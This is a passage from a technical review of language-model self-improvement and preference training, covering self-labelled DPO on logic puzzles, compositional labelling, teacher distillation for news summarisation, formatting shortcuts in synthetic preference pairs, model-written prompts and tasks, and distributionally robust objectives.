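The warning may not apply to larger models. Wu and colleagues also trained LLaMA-2-70B on GSM8K with the alternating method, and its accuracy on MATH rose, whereas Mistral-7B's had fallen. They suggest that this kind of generalisation emerges with scale. However, the 70B model also came from a different family and was the only one trained with LoRA, so size isn't the only possible explanation.

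A later NeurIPS 2025 paper, *Reversal Is Structural*, argues that such losses are not due to chance. It maps mathematics problems onto a graph of the concepts they depend on and reports that the losses are concentrated in one part of the graph. An average score can hide such losses if few of the test problems require the affected skills.

How often a model already succeeds also affects which method works best. Wu and colleagues repeated their training with three models on four tasks and measured how many of each model's sampled answers were correct after the initial SFT. In all eight cases where more than half were correct, a method that included DPO did best. In three of the other four, iterative SFT did best. On MATH, for example, Llama 3 8B went from a starting score of 15.3% to 18.7% with iterative SFT and 15.7% with iterative DPO. This is probably because DPO needs a correct and an incorrect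 solution to the same problem, and a model produces few correct solutions to problems that are hard for it. Preference training may therefore help least with hard problems, where developers most want improvement.

### Logic puzzles without outside labels

Without an answer key, the model has to label its own solutions. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, tested how much this hurts performance on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights. If Bob were a knight, Ann would be one too, but then her statement would be false. So Bob is a knave and Ann is a knight. Each extra person doubles the number of possible answers, from 4 with two people to 256 with eight.

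The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight model from Google, on puzzles with two or three people and tested it on puzzles with up to eight. The model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution 16 times. A solution could serve as a chosen response if at least 60% of its verdicts were "correct", or as a rejected response if at least 60% were "incorrect". The researchers discarded the other solutions and used DPO to train the model on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. For comparison, they also trained it on pairs labelled using the true solutions.

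The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved. Training used puzzles with two or three people unless the row says otherwise.

| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 31.0 | 10.3 | 31.0 |
| Own labels, one round | 70.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 40.7 |
| Own labels, three rounds | 75.2 | 49.6 | 19.7 | 44.1 |
| Own labels, then own labels on 4–5 people | 76.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 | 44.8 |
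| Oracle labels, one round | 78.4 | 52.6 | 21.4 | 46.6 |
| Oracle labels, then oracle labels on 4–5 people | 84.2 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 53.3 |
| Own labels, then oracle labels | 82.4 | 58.6 | 30.2 | 53.2 |
| Oracle labels, then own labels on 4–5 people | 80.3 | 53.7 | 22.9 | 48.0 |

The gains carried over to larger puzzles. After one round of training on its own labels, the model solved 17.5% of puzzles with six to eight people, up from 10.3%. Its own labels remained useful as the puzzles grew, producing 54% of the improvement from oracle labels on puzzles with two or three people, 67% with four or five, and 65% with six to eight. So poor labels reduced the gains on familiar puzzles as well as unfamiliar ones. The model still failed on more than 80% of the largest puzzles, and one round with oracle labels didn't help much more.

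Qi and colleagues report that self-made labels trail oracle labels by about 8 to 13 points, but they compare every method with the oracle's score after two rounds of training, 53.3%. The gap is 5.9 points after one round with each kind of label, and 8.5 points after two rounds with each, the second on puzzles with four or five people. In both comparisons, training on the model's own labels yields about 62% of the improvement from oracle labels.

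The gap may be somewhat larger in practice, because these are the model's best results from several settings. Qi and colleagues tried four thresholds for the share of verdicts that must agree. In the second round on larger puzzles, accuracy ranged from 40.1% to 44.8% depending on the threshold, so with a poor choice the round added nothing. A developer without correct answers could not directly tell which threshold was best.

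Training on harder puzzles seems to have mattered less than training for a second round. Two rounds of self-labelling on small puzzles gave 43.3%, only 1.5 points less than when the second round used larger puzzles, and scores varied by about that much between runs. When the first round used the model's own labels and the second used oracle labels, the result was almost the same with small puzzles in the second round (53.2%) as with larger ones (53.3%).

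The order of the labels made a bigger difference. Training the model first on its own labels and then on oracle labels worked as well as two oracle rounds. After training on oracle labels, a round of self-labelling added at most 1.4 points and lowered accuracy with two of the four thresholds. Qi and colleagues suggest future work on combining limited human labels with self-training, with the human labels first, but their results favour the opposite order, at least on these puzzles.

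### Which models can label their own solutions

Self-labelling worked much better for some models than for others. The table below shows the percentage of all puzzles solved after one round of training on small puzzles. In the "revision" column, the model criticised and revised its solutions, and each pair consisted of a solution it judged incorrect and the next version, which it judged correct.

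| Model | Before | Own labels | Own labels with revision | Oracle labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.3 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 30.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

The two models that started out weakest gained only 13–16% as much as they did with oracle labels, while the two strongest gained around 60% as much without revision. As with on-policy data, a model that is strong enough on one task may be too weak on another.

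How often a model mislabels preference pairs helps explain the pattern. Suppose a model accepts a share *a* of correct solutions and a share *b* of incorrect ones. Given one solution of each kind, it forms a correctly labelled pair with probability a(1 − b) and a reversed pair with probability b(1 − a), if its verdicts are independent. Qi and colleagues measured these shares on 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions. Gemma 4B accepted 52% of the correct solutions and 42% of the incorrect ones, so about 60% of the pairs it labelled would have the right label. Gemma 1B accepted 32% and 30%, so only about 52% would, close to the 50% expected by chance.

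Labels can therefore be very noisy and still improve a model, as long as they are right more often than wrong. They can also get better over time. After one round of training, Gemma 4B accepted 62% of correct solutions and 18% of incorrect ones, which would order about 88% of pairs correctly. The samples are small, so these percentages are rough.

Revision helped the 4B and 12B models but not the 1B model. In a sample of 100 puzzles, one round of revision by the 4B model corrected 27 wrong solutions and made 12 correct ones wrong. The 1B model made both kinds of change about equally often, especially on harder puzzles.

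The 12B model's result is the best evidence that self-made labels can replace an answer key. With self-made labels and revision, it solved 52.8% of the puzzles, compared with 53.6% with oracle labels, and it did slightly better on the largest puzzles (27.5% to 27.0%). But oracle labels had raised its accuracy by only 6.1 points, so self-made labels needed only a small gain to match them. Also, only the self-labelled model had revised solutions, and applying an answer key to revised solutions might have worked better than either method.

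*A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) also finds that gains depend on how difficult the task is for the model. In tests of several models on GSM8K and of Qwen3-8B on other mathematics problems, repeated self-training helped little or made results worse when a task was too easy or too hard for the model. It kept improving results for longer on moderately difficult tasks.

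### From general reasoning problems to other tests

Larger puzzles are still the same kind of task. For a broader test, Qi and colleagues trained models on 20,000 self-labelled examples from OpenThoughts3, a collection of reasoning problems that includes proofs and science questions. They then measured percentage accuracy on five other benchmarks. MATH500 is a sample of MATH problems, and TabMWP contains mathematics problems about tables.

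| Test | Gemma 3 4B: before | Gemma 3 4B: after | Qwen2.5-7B: before | Qwen2.5-7B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.2 | 89.0 | 90.2 | 90.6 |
| MATH500 | 75.8 | 77.4 | 73.5 | 76.0 |
| MATH, hardest level | 53.7 | 55.1 | 49.7 | 51.5 |
| TabMWP | 84.5 | 87.4 | 91.9 | 92.3 |
| Knights and knaves | 31.0 | 33.2 | 18.1 | 17.6 |

Most scores rose, but none by more than 3 points. Scores on the hardest MATH problems rose for both models, by nearly as many points as on MATH500, so there is no sign here that gains on easier problems came at the expense of harder ones.

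The last row is the clearest test of transfer to a different task. Gemma gained 2.2 points on the logic puzzles, compared with 9.7 after one round of training on small puzzles. Qwen lost half a point. When the researchers doubled Gemma's training set from 20,000 to 40,000 pairs, its scores on the puzzles and on TabMWP fell slightly.

Qi and colleagues think the gains were small because a model can't reliably judge open-ended solutions. That may be part of the reason, but they had no oracle labels for OpenThoughts3, so they couldn't measure how much correct labels would have helped. Their other tests also complicate the explanation, because Gemma 4B gained most on the puzzles, where its verdicts were right 53–60% of the time, compared with 81–89% on MATH problems. The model may have had less room to improve in mathematics, where it started out much stronger.

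Judging accuracy also depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. On the same puzzles, Gemma 27B's accuracy as a judge ranged from 68% to 90% across four prompts, and was lowest with the prompt written specifically for these puzzles.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

A model can score higher because it has learned to solve new problems or because it more reliably solves problems it previously solved only sometimes. To tell these apart, Wu and colleagues collected the test problems that a model answered correctly after further training but not after the initial SFT. They then gave the earlier model up to 64 attempts at each one. It solved nearly all of the mathematics, programming and common-sense problems at least once. They conclude that further training mainly made the model better at selecting correct answers it could already produce.

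In one example, the model had to work out how many grams of chips a person can eat from a 300-gram bag without exceeding a daily calorie target. The correct answer is 48. In the early rounds, the model's most likely answer was 1,050 grams, more than three bags, although some of its sampled solutions reached 48. In a later round, 48 became its most likely answer.

Qi and colleagues found a similar pattern. Over three rounds of self-labelling, Gemma 4B's single-attempt accuracy on the puzzles rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, but the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts barely changed, from 78.0% to 78.8%. On MATH500, single-attempt accuracy rose from 75.8% to 78.3%, while the share solved at least once in 32 attempts stayed at about 94%.

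These results fit *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang and colleagues, 2025), which describes self-improvement as "sharpening", a shift of probability towards responses that the model already rates highly. In the paper's theory, self-training with SFT works as well as any method can if the starting model already gives good responses enough probability. Reinforcement learning can do better by exploring new responses during training. This dependence on the starting model therefore applies most directly to training that only selects among that model's answers.

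Counting a problem as solved after one success in many attempts overstates a model's existing abilities, because some successes are luck. This is a serious problem for the logic puzzles. Averaged over the seven puzzle sizes, 32 random guesses would include the right answer about 60% of the time, which makes Gemma's 78% much less impressive. A model also makes fewer lucky guesses as it becomes more confident, so a constant score over 32 attempts could hide some learning. Common-sense questions with five options have the same weakness, since 64 guesses would almost always include the right one. The evidence from GSM8K and MATH is better because their answers are harder to guess.

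Greater reliability can also be valuable. A model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, so by this test it can already solve the problem. But a user without an answer key can't tell which attempt is right. If training makes the model usually give the correct answer, it becomes useful on that problem for the first time.

### Does keeping solutions varied help?

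Wu and colleagues also found that solutions became less varied with each round, whichever method they used. The wording, the meaning and, on GSM8K, the equations all became more alike, in both correct and incorrect solutions. The researchers suggest that this may be why performance is limited on harder problems, since a model that relies on a few familiar approaches has fewer alternatives when those fail.

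In *DIVE*, Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) tried to prevent this loss by changing which solutions go into the preference pairs. Their method keeps the solutions from all earlier rounds and removes those whose meaning is very far from the rest. It then repeatedly adds the solution that most increases the variety of those already picked. An answer key still determines which solutions are correct. They trained Mistral-7B for up to six rounds on GSM8K or MATH and tested it on new problems from the same dataset.

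The table shows each method's best round. Every round used 50 new solutions per problem. The variety scores are the same kinds used in the summarisation studies and cover only correct solutions.

| Test and method | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, ordinary | 0.309 | 0.106 | 71.8% | 97.5% |
| GSM8K, DIVE | 0.448 | 0.152 | 72.2% | 97.2% |
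| MATH, ordinary | 0.612 | 0.228 | 18.6% | 60.6% |
| MATH, DIVE | 0.692 | 0.273 | 19.4% | 58.6% |

DIVE made solutions up to 45% more varied without lowering single-attempt accuracy. Variety also rose on measures that the method hadn't used to pick solutions. But the extra variety didn't consistently help the model solve more problems. On MATH, the share of problems solved within 50 attempts fell by 2 points, while in a version with 10 new solutions per problem it rose from 58.0% to 61.0%.

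Neither result measures transfer, because Qin and colleagues always trained and tested on problems from the same source. To find out whether variety protects performance on harder problems, someone would have to train with DIVE on GSM8K and test on MATH, as Wu and colleagues did with the ordinary methods. Qin and colleagues did find that, over the rounds, the variety of correct solutions fell most on the easiest problems (by 44%) and least on the hardest (by 20%). Variety would probably be most useful on the hardest problems, though these are still problems of a familiar kind.

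### Building labels for hard problems from easier ones

The strongest evidence that models can go beyond their initial abilities comes from *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers split each hard problem into easier parts, had the model answer them, and combined its answers into a label for the whole problem. The model then learned to answer the whole problem in one go, and the next round used harder problems. They trained the model with SFT on these labels, not on preference pairs, but preference pairs pose the same labelling difficulty.

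For example, a model may fail to say in which year the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 died. It can still answer that George III issued the proclamation and that George III died in 1820, and 1820 becomes the label for the original question. If ε is the chance that the model gets at least one part wrong, and ξ is the chance that the combined answer would be wrong even with correct parts, then

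error rate of the combined labels ≤ ε + ξ

The combined labels are more accurate than the model's direct answers whenever ε + ξ is below the error rate of the direct answers. If a question has four parts and the model gets each one wrong 5% of the time, errors in the parts make at most 20% of the labels wrong. The same model might get far more than 20% of such questions wrong when answering directly.

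In their first experiments, Shin and colleagues trained small models from scratch. A model that had learned to add numbers with up to 7 digits progressed to adding numbers with up to 23 digits, and one that had learned to find a route through a single room progressed to finding routes through 13 connected rooms. When the models labelled the harder problems directly, they made little or no progress on either task.

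The gains also appeared with ordinary language models. Qwen3.5-2B learned to write sequences of two to four computer commands and also improved on sequences of five and six. Three Qwen models with 2 to 9 billion parameters improved on questions that require several facts. Their accuracy on four-step questions also rose during the first two rounds, which used two-step and then three-step questions. Direct self-labelling of the same problems again achieved little.

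The method has clear limits, and Shin and colleagues demonstrate each of them:

- **Errors in the parts.** A navigation model that started at 99.4% accuracy on single rooms reached an average of 80.9% on larger layouts, while one that started at 79.9% reached only 19.4%.
- **Errors in combining them.** To add 1160 and 2245, the method adds 11 to 22 and 60 to 45, then joins 33 and 105 into 33105 instead of 3405. Training on such labels made the model worse after some early gains. Removing them restored its progress, and the model still learned to handle carrying in new positions.
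- **Gaps in what the labels cover.** The 2B model was 88% accurate on command sequences if all the commands had appeared in sequences during training. It was only 46% accurate if it had practised every command on its own but none of them in a sequence.

One experiment is hard to explain as sharpening, because the model learned to do something it had never done before. A small model that had learned to apply one or two operations to a piece of text had to apply five in a row. With GRPO alone, it never produced a correct result in a large number of attempts, so it received no reward and learned nothing, even with twice the computation. After a short period of training on combined labels, of which only 77% were correct, GRPO steadily improved its accuracy.

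However, the extra ability came partly from outside the model. In this experiment, GRPO rewarded correct final answers. In all the experiments, the researchers or the dataset supplied the way to split each problem and the rule for combining the parts. The model's own labels helped on harder problems because people had already told it how those problems relate to easier ones. Shin and colleagues leave open how a model could find such a breakdown itself, which it would need to do on a task that nobody has analysed in advance.

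## Can synthetic preferences for the new domain close the gap?

A developer adapting a summarisation model from Reddit posts to news usually has plenty of news articles, but may have no human comparisons of their summaries. A language model can summarise the articles and label some summaries as better than others, producing preference pairs for the new domain without new human labels. In the study by Karouzos and colleagues, this approach gave the highest news scores. However, a much larger model wrote the preferred summaries, and nearly all of the improvement came before any preference training.

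### Summaries from a larger model

The larger model, or teacher, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote three summaries of each news article. Each became the chosen response in a preference pair, and the dataset's own summary of the article was always the rejected response. The smaller model was trained on the teacher's summaries with SFT, then went through preference training on the pairs. For PPO and GRPO, the pairs were used to train a reward model, which scored the smaller model's own summaries. Karouzos and colleagues call this method pseudo-labelling, and it uses none of the human preferences from Reddit.

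The table gives percentage win rates against the human-written references. The diversity column shows how much 16 summaries of the same news article differed in meaning.

| Training on the teacher's news data | Llama: Reddit | Llama: news | Llama: diversity | OLMo: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 95.70 | 83.37 | 0.07 | 70.54 |
| SFT, then DPO | 95.79 | 78.50 | 0.07 | 72.26 |
| SFT, then KTO | 95.37 | 83.01 | 0.07 | 70.16 |
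| SFT, then ORPO | 96.80 | 82.38 | 0.08 | 71.45 |
| SFT, then PPO | 71.87 | 61.42 | 0.22 | 60.92 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 87.16 | 80.19 | 0.25 | 68.89 |

In the first version of the paper, Karouzos and colleagues gave two Reddit scores for Llama with PPO, 31.87% in the text and 71.87% in the table. In the latest version, they dropped the sentence with the lower score and kept a gap of 10.45 points, which matches the higher score.

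Without the teacher, mixed SFT followed by DPO on Reddit preferences gave the best news scores, 68.50% for Llama and 66.90% for OLMo. SFT on the teacher's summaries beat these by 15 points for Llama and 4 points for OLMo. Adding preference training after that lowered Llama's score with every method, including by 5 points with DPO. It raised OLMo's score by only 2 points with DPO and 1 point with ORPO. The procedure is therefore mainly distillation, training a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

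Imitation also needed little data. With a tenth of the synthetic examples, Llama's news score was 83.68% after SFT and 77.08% after DPO, about the same as with the full set. Karouzos and colleagues infer that the relevance of the data matters more than its volume. The result rules out volume as the main cause, but a model could need few examples because the teacher's style is easy to copy.

### Teacher quality or domain match?

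Training on the teacher's news summaries changes both the texts and the quality of the summaries. To separate the two effects, Karouzos and colleagues also had the teacher summarise Reddit posts, then trained Llama on those summaries. Together with two SFT results from their main experiment, this covers all four combinations of text source and summary quality.

| SFT data | Win rate on Reddit | Win rate on news |
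|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts, original summaries | 59.57% | 36.07% |
| Reddit posts, teacher's summaries | 72.41% | 44.15% |
| News articles, original summaries | 66.20% | 54.90% |
| News articles, teacher's summaries | 95.70% | 83.37% |

Using the teacher's summaries and switching from Reddit to news reinforce each other, so no single percentage split describes their effects. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the match between training and test domains accounts for most of the benefit. They start from the first row and bring in the teacher's Reddit summaries, which raise the news score by 8 points, then switch to the teacher's news summaries, which add another 39. In the other order, switching to news with the original summaries adds 19 points and bringing in the teacher adds 28, so the teacher accounts for most of the benefit.

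Domain match can't explain all of the news data's advantage. In the Reddit column, the model trained on the teacher's news summaries did 23 points better than the one trained on its Reddit summaries, although domain match would favour the second model. The size of the news dataset can't explain this either, because a tenth of it still gave 92.75% on Reddit. Summary length may be a factor. The news articles average 760 tokens and the Reddit posts 310, so the teacher may have written longer and fuller summaries of the articles, and the win rates aren't corrected for length.

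### A test that resembles the training

The training pairs also closely resemble the test. In each pair, the teacher's summary is marked as better than the original, and in the test, a judge decides whether the model's summary is better than the original. Karouzos and colleagues gave 200 of the news pairs to GPT-5-nano, the judge they used for the test, and it preferred the teacher's summary in 96.5% of them. They treat this as a check on the quality of the pairs. It also means that a student that copied the teacher perfectly would win about 96.5% of the test comparisons, whether or not news readers would agree with the judge. The study's human annotators rated answers to questions but no summaries, so their ratings can't show whether people agree with the judge about summaries.

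On cooking questions, the benefit depended on the model. SFT on the teacher's answers raised Llama's win rate to 76.04%, compared with 64.94% for SFT on the forum's cooking answers. For OLMo, the two figures were 66.74% and 66.68%.

Karouzos and colleagues then gave Llama's cooking answers to a second judge, told to look for a professional culinary voice and penalise engineering jargon. Under this judge, the model trained with SFT and DPO on the teacher's cooking answers gained 3.5 points, while the one trained with SFT and DPO on engineering lost 3.8. They describe the gain as genuine adaptation to the domain, but the judge may have rewarded polished prose, which the teacher writes and people on a forum often don't. The model trained with SFT on real cooking answers lost 3.5 points, slightly more than the one trained with SFT on engineering answers (3.0), though a judge sensitive mainly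 to the subject should have favoured the model trained on cooking.

The safety test avoids the overlap because OpenAI's moderation system rates each response on its own. After training on the teacher's responses to requests about violence, Llama passed on more than 95% of such requests with every method except PPO, compared with 33% for the pretrained model. This is good evidence that a teacher can pass on a behaviour in a new domain, though Karouzos and colleagues had explicitly told the teacher to decline harmful requests, and that instruction is also an outside source of information. OLMo reached 95.64% after SFT, but DPO on the same teacher's pairs lowered this to 63.14%, while KTO and ORPO caused no such drop.

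### The cost in variety

Llama's diversity score for meaning was 0.30 after SFT on the original news summaries, but 0.07 after SFT on the teacher's summaries (the first version of the paper gave 0.06–0.07 for the offline methods). At 0.07, sixteen summaries of one article had nearly the same meaning. SFT alone produced the whole drop, so the cause is imitation of the teacher rather than preference optimisation. The study doesn't report the teacher's own diversity, so it is unclear whether the student is more repetitive than the teacher.

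For a news summary, some of this loss is harmless. The summaries also contradicted one another less often, and a reader who wants one reliable summary does not need sixteen different ones. Similarity between summaries of different articles is a bigger problem. Karouzos and colleagues found that summaries of articles about food trends, a Greek island and football rules all opened with "The article discusses" and continued in the same pattern. They counted this pattern in about 10% of the student's summaries, 10.5% of the teacher's and 0.2% of the human references, so the student reproduced it at almost exactly the teacher's rate. They overstate the problem when they describe it as a collapse into a single template, since about 90% of the summaries lack the pattern, but the win rate did not reveal the pattern at all.

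GRPO offers a partial solution. Its diversity score was 0.25, compared with 0.07 for the SFT model it started from, and its news score was 3 points lower. GRPO must therefore have restored some diversity, although Karouzos and colleagues write that online methods preserve it. PPO restored nearly as much but lost 22 points on news, which suggests that it had partly unlearned the teacher's way of writing.

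### When one model writes every chosen answer

There is a plausible reason why DPO gained so little from the teacher's pairs. If the same model writes every chosen response, a policy can learn to recognise that model's habits instead of learning what makes a response good. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work this out for pairs in which one fixed model always writes the chosen response and another always writes the rejected one. Suppose a share p_c of the chosen responses and a share p_r of the rejected ones have some irrelevant feature, such as bold text. Someone who sees only that feature, and guesses at random when both responses or neither have it, can identify the chosen response with accuracy

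½ + ½ · |p_c − p_r|

When one model writes the chosen responses and another writes the rejected ones, a classifier can partly tell them apart by formatting. If 80% of the chosen responses and 10% of the rejected ones use bold text, checking for bold text alone gives 85% accuracy. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because their habits still differ by the same amount. With many models on both sides, the habits partly cancel out.

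Curci and colleagues tested synthetic preferences using a dataset of prompts for mathematics, coding and following instructions. Its original responses came from many models, and a model judge had ranked them. The researchers made new datasets by replacing these responses with ones from a single pair of models in the same family, always marking the larger model's response as chosen. They then trained OLMo2-1B with DPO. The original data raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.1 on average. During training, models learned to separate chosen from rejected responses much more accurately on the single-pair data, but this was of little use on the benchmarks. For two of the pairs, the researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish chosen from rejected responses to school mathematics problems using only their formatting. It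 ranked a random chosen response above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair and 100% for the other.

The original dataset also had a judge, so the number of models wasn't the only difference. In another experiment, Curci and colleagues drew responses from nine models and ranked them by the models' benchmark scores, without a judge. Compared with the average single pair of models, this increased the gain from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma2-2B and from 0.6 to 1.5 for Qwen2-1.5B. Mistral-7B didn't benefit, and all the results stayed well below those with the judged data. Using a variety of models to write the responses helps, but it doesn't replace judging each pair of responses.

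In the news experiment, the rejected summaries came from many human writers, so only the chosen summaries had a single author. The "article discusses" pattern alone would identify the teacher's summary about 55% of the time. Length and layout could raise that rate much further, though nobody has measured their effect for those pairs.

### Pairs from the model's own answers

If a teacher model's habits are the problem, the model being trained could write both the chosen and the rejected responses. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared these self-generated pairs with distillation on six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one version, the model answered each of 10,000 prompts several times, and a separate reward model picked the best and worst answers. In another, GPT-4o wrote the chosen answer and the model wrote the rejected one.

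Each model in the paper's main results had the same average score on five benchmarks of knowledge and common sense whether it was trained on GPT-4o's answers or its own (0.58 for Llama-3.1-8B, for example). These benchmarks are unlike the general chat prompts used for training. Mistral-7B's scores on individual benchmarks did differ. It scored 0.50 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with GPT-4o's answers and 0.39 with its own, but 0.37 on MMLU with GPT-4o's answers and 0.43 with its own. Most of the other scores barely differed between any of the datasets, so these benchmarks may be too insensitive to DPO to show which data is better.

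The source of the preference pairs made a clear difference in safety training. Wang and colleagues trained models on prompts from a safety dataset and tested them on 100 harmful requests from a separate benchmark, AdvBench. The models trained on their own answers complied least often. Those trained on pairs in which a stronger model's answer was automatically marked as chosen did worst. When the stronger model was GPT-4o, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, a sign that the pairs were too easy to tell apart. Choosing the best and worst answers from a pool of eleven models gave results in between. The same reward model labelled the pool's answers and the model's own, so labelling can't be why the model's own answers worked better. OLMo became less safe after DPO on the teacher's pairs, which fits this pattern, but Llama did not.

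The self-generated pairs still depended on an outside reward model. If the model also labels the pairs, the labels will reflect its existing preferences, which may not suit a new domain. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports that preferences form separate clusters in a model's internal activations, but that alignment training can erase the clusters for less conventional preferences. A model trained to favour friendly, thorough answers may have lost much of its ability to identify what an editor of terse news bulletins would choose.

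The remedy in that work is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, on a few hundred pairs with outside labels. The probe then labels a large collection of unlabelled pairs. Training on these labels consistently improved on SFT and on random labels, with about a hundredth of the usual annotation. IPO was more robust to the probe's mistakes than DPO, which got worse unless the researchers softened the labels. Language models did almost all of the judging in the tests, which is awkward because the method is meant to capture preferences that such judges may not share.

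Preference labels can also only compare answers that the model produces. *Customizing Speech Recognition Model with Large Language Model Feedback* (2025) adapted a speech recogniser to unlabelled recordings from new settings, such as orders at Starbucks. Feedback from an outside language model led to 8% fewer word errors than training the recogniser on its own most confident transcripts. But the researchers believe some rare food names never appeared in any sampled transcript, so no feedback could teach the recogniser to write them.

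### Prompts written by a model

So far, the prompts have come from an existing collection. A developer with few examples of a new task might have a model write more of them. Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, introduced a method called eva, in which a "creator" writes prompts and a "solver" learns to answer them. A round has three steps:

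1. The solver writes six answers to each prompt, and an outside reward model scores them.
2. The method samples a quarter of the prompts, favouring those with a large difference between the best and worst scores.
3. The creator rewrites the sampled prompts, for instance by adding a constraint or moving the idea to another subject, and the solver trains on a mixture of 80% new prompts and 20% old ones.

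If one prompt's answers score between 0.2 and 0.9 and another's between 0.80 and 0.85, the first is 14 times as likely to be picked. Under this rule, the solver practises most on prompts it sometimes answers well and sometimes badly. A prompt from a new domain would not be picked if all six answers were equally poor, even though the solver has most to learn from such prompts.

Ye and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B with one round of DPO on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, which raised its win rate on Arena-Hard from 41.3% to 51.6%. A second round raised it to 60.1% with eva's prompts and to 59.8% with 10,000 new UltraFeedback prompts, mostly from people, so eva's prompts worked as well as new ones. With SimPO instead of DPO, eva's prompts gave a win rate 6 points higher than the new ones did. The size of the advantage depends on the training settings. After three rounds of DPO with 10,000 prompts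 each, the win rate was 61.2% with UltraFeedback prompts alone and 62.0% with eva used from the second round on. With 20,000 prompts per round, the figures were 46.8% and 60.0%, respectively.

Selecting prompts without rewriting them gave 55.3%, and rewriting a random selection gave 57.5%, so both steps contributed. However, the original prompts and the reward model came from outside the language model, and the rewriting may have too, since the software setup lists both Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemma-2-9B for that step.

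The gains on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, did not extend to other kinds of task. After the round with eva, accuracy went from 24.6% to 24.3% on GSM8K, from 52.6% to 53.0% on MMLU-Pro and from 34.8% to 34.2% on TruthfulQA. The GSM8K result is surprising because the creator wrote more mathematics and coding prompts in each round. The score is also suspiciously low for this model, given that Mistral-7B, which is smaller and older, reached 62% after SFT. The test may mostly have measured whether answers were in the expected format.

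### Tasks that come with their own check

Since 2025, several systems have gone further by having a model invent tasks and learn from its own attempts, usually through reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs. The overview in *Learning What to Practice* (2026) shows that they differ in how they judge answers. Absolute Zero writes programming tasks and runs the code to check the answers. R-Few uses labelled examples, and SPICE takes questions and reference answers from documents. Agent0 can use tools, but it trains on the majority answer among its own attempts, which can be wrong.

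Some checks are only partly external. *SPELL* (2025) describes an earlier system, the Self-Challenging Agent, in which the model writes the functions that verify its solutions. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) give the model only a topic, such as algebra word problems. The model writes the questions and, for programming, the tests as well. A computer runs such tests reliably, but if the model has misunderstood the task, its tests can contain the same misunderstanding. The researchers report gains on multiplication, algebra and programming benchmarks, but they had named these topics in the prompts, so the gains aren't evidence of transfer to a different task.

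*Search Self-play* (2025) argues that earlier systems of this kind are limited by what the model already knows, and has the model write questions whose answers it can verify against retrieved documents. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to open-ended questions, which have no single right answer. One copy of the model reads a document and sets a task based on it. A second copy searches for the relevant information and writes an answer. A third copy, which doesn't change during training, writes marking criteria from the document and grades the answer. All three start as the same model, but the grader has the source document, so it can catch errors that the writer can't.

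Kwan and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Training on open-ended tasks raised scores by up to 13.8 points on seven benchmarks of short factual questions, which the models had not practised. All three also did better on these benchmarks than versions trained on about 9,000 curated prompts. This is the best result here for transfer from tasks that a model sets itself. However, the practice and test tasks both involve answering factual questions, and better searching accounts for part of the improvement on the open-ended tasks.

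The quality of the marking criteria was the main limit on the grader. For news summaries, a model could use the article to write criteria for factual accuracy. The article would be less help in writing criteria for the summary's length or for which facts readers want first, and those are the preferences that may differ between Reddit and a newspaper.

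## Do worst-case training objectives do better?

Developers can change the training objective, instead of making more data, so that the policy also does well on data somewhat different from what they have. In published tests, this usually adds a few points on shifted data. However, most of those shifts were mild, and a model can get worse if the objective guards against too wide a range of shifts.

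### The worst distribution within reach

Ordinary DPO minimises the average loss over the training data. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the loss under the worst distribution within a set distance of that data:

min over π, max over D with d(D, D_train) ≤ ρ, of E_D[loss(π)]

Here d measures the distance between two distributions, and the uncertainty set contains every distribution D within a radius ρ of the training distribution D_train. At ρ = 0, the objective is the ordinary average. SRPO also has a min-max objective, but its opponent rewrites answers, whereas the opponent here changes the data.

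For example, suppose 90% of the training pairs concern Reddit posts and 10% concern news articles, and a developer must choose among three policies. The last three columns give the average loss for different shares of news articles.

| Policy | Loss on Reddit | Loss on news | 10% news | 40% news | 100% news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
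| C | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Ordinary training would choose A. Here ρ is the largest share of the data that can move from one group to the other (the total variation distance). At ρ = 0.3, news can make up 40% of the data, and B has the lowest worst-case loss. At ρ = 0.1, news can make up only 20%, and A still wins, with a worst-case loss of 0.40 against 0.42 for B. At ρ = 0.9, C wins, although it beats B only when more than 80% of the prompts concern news.

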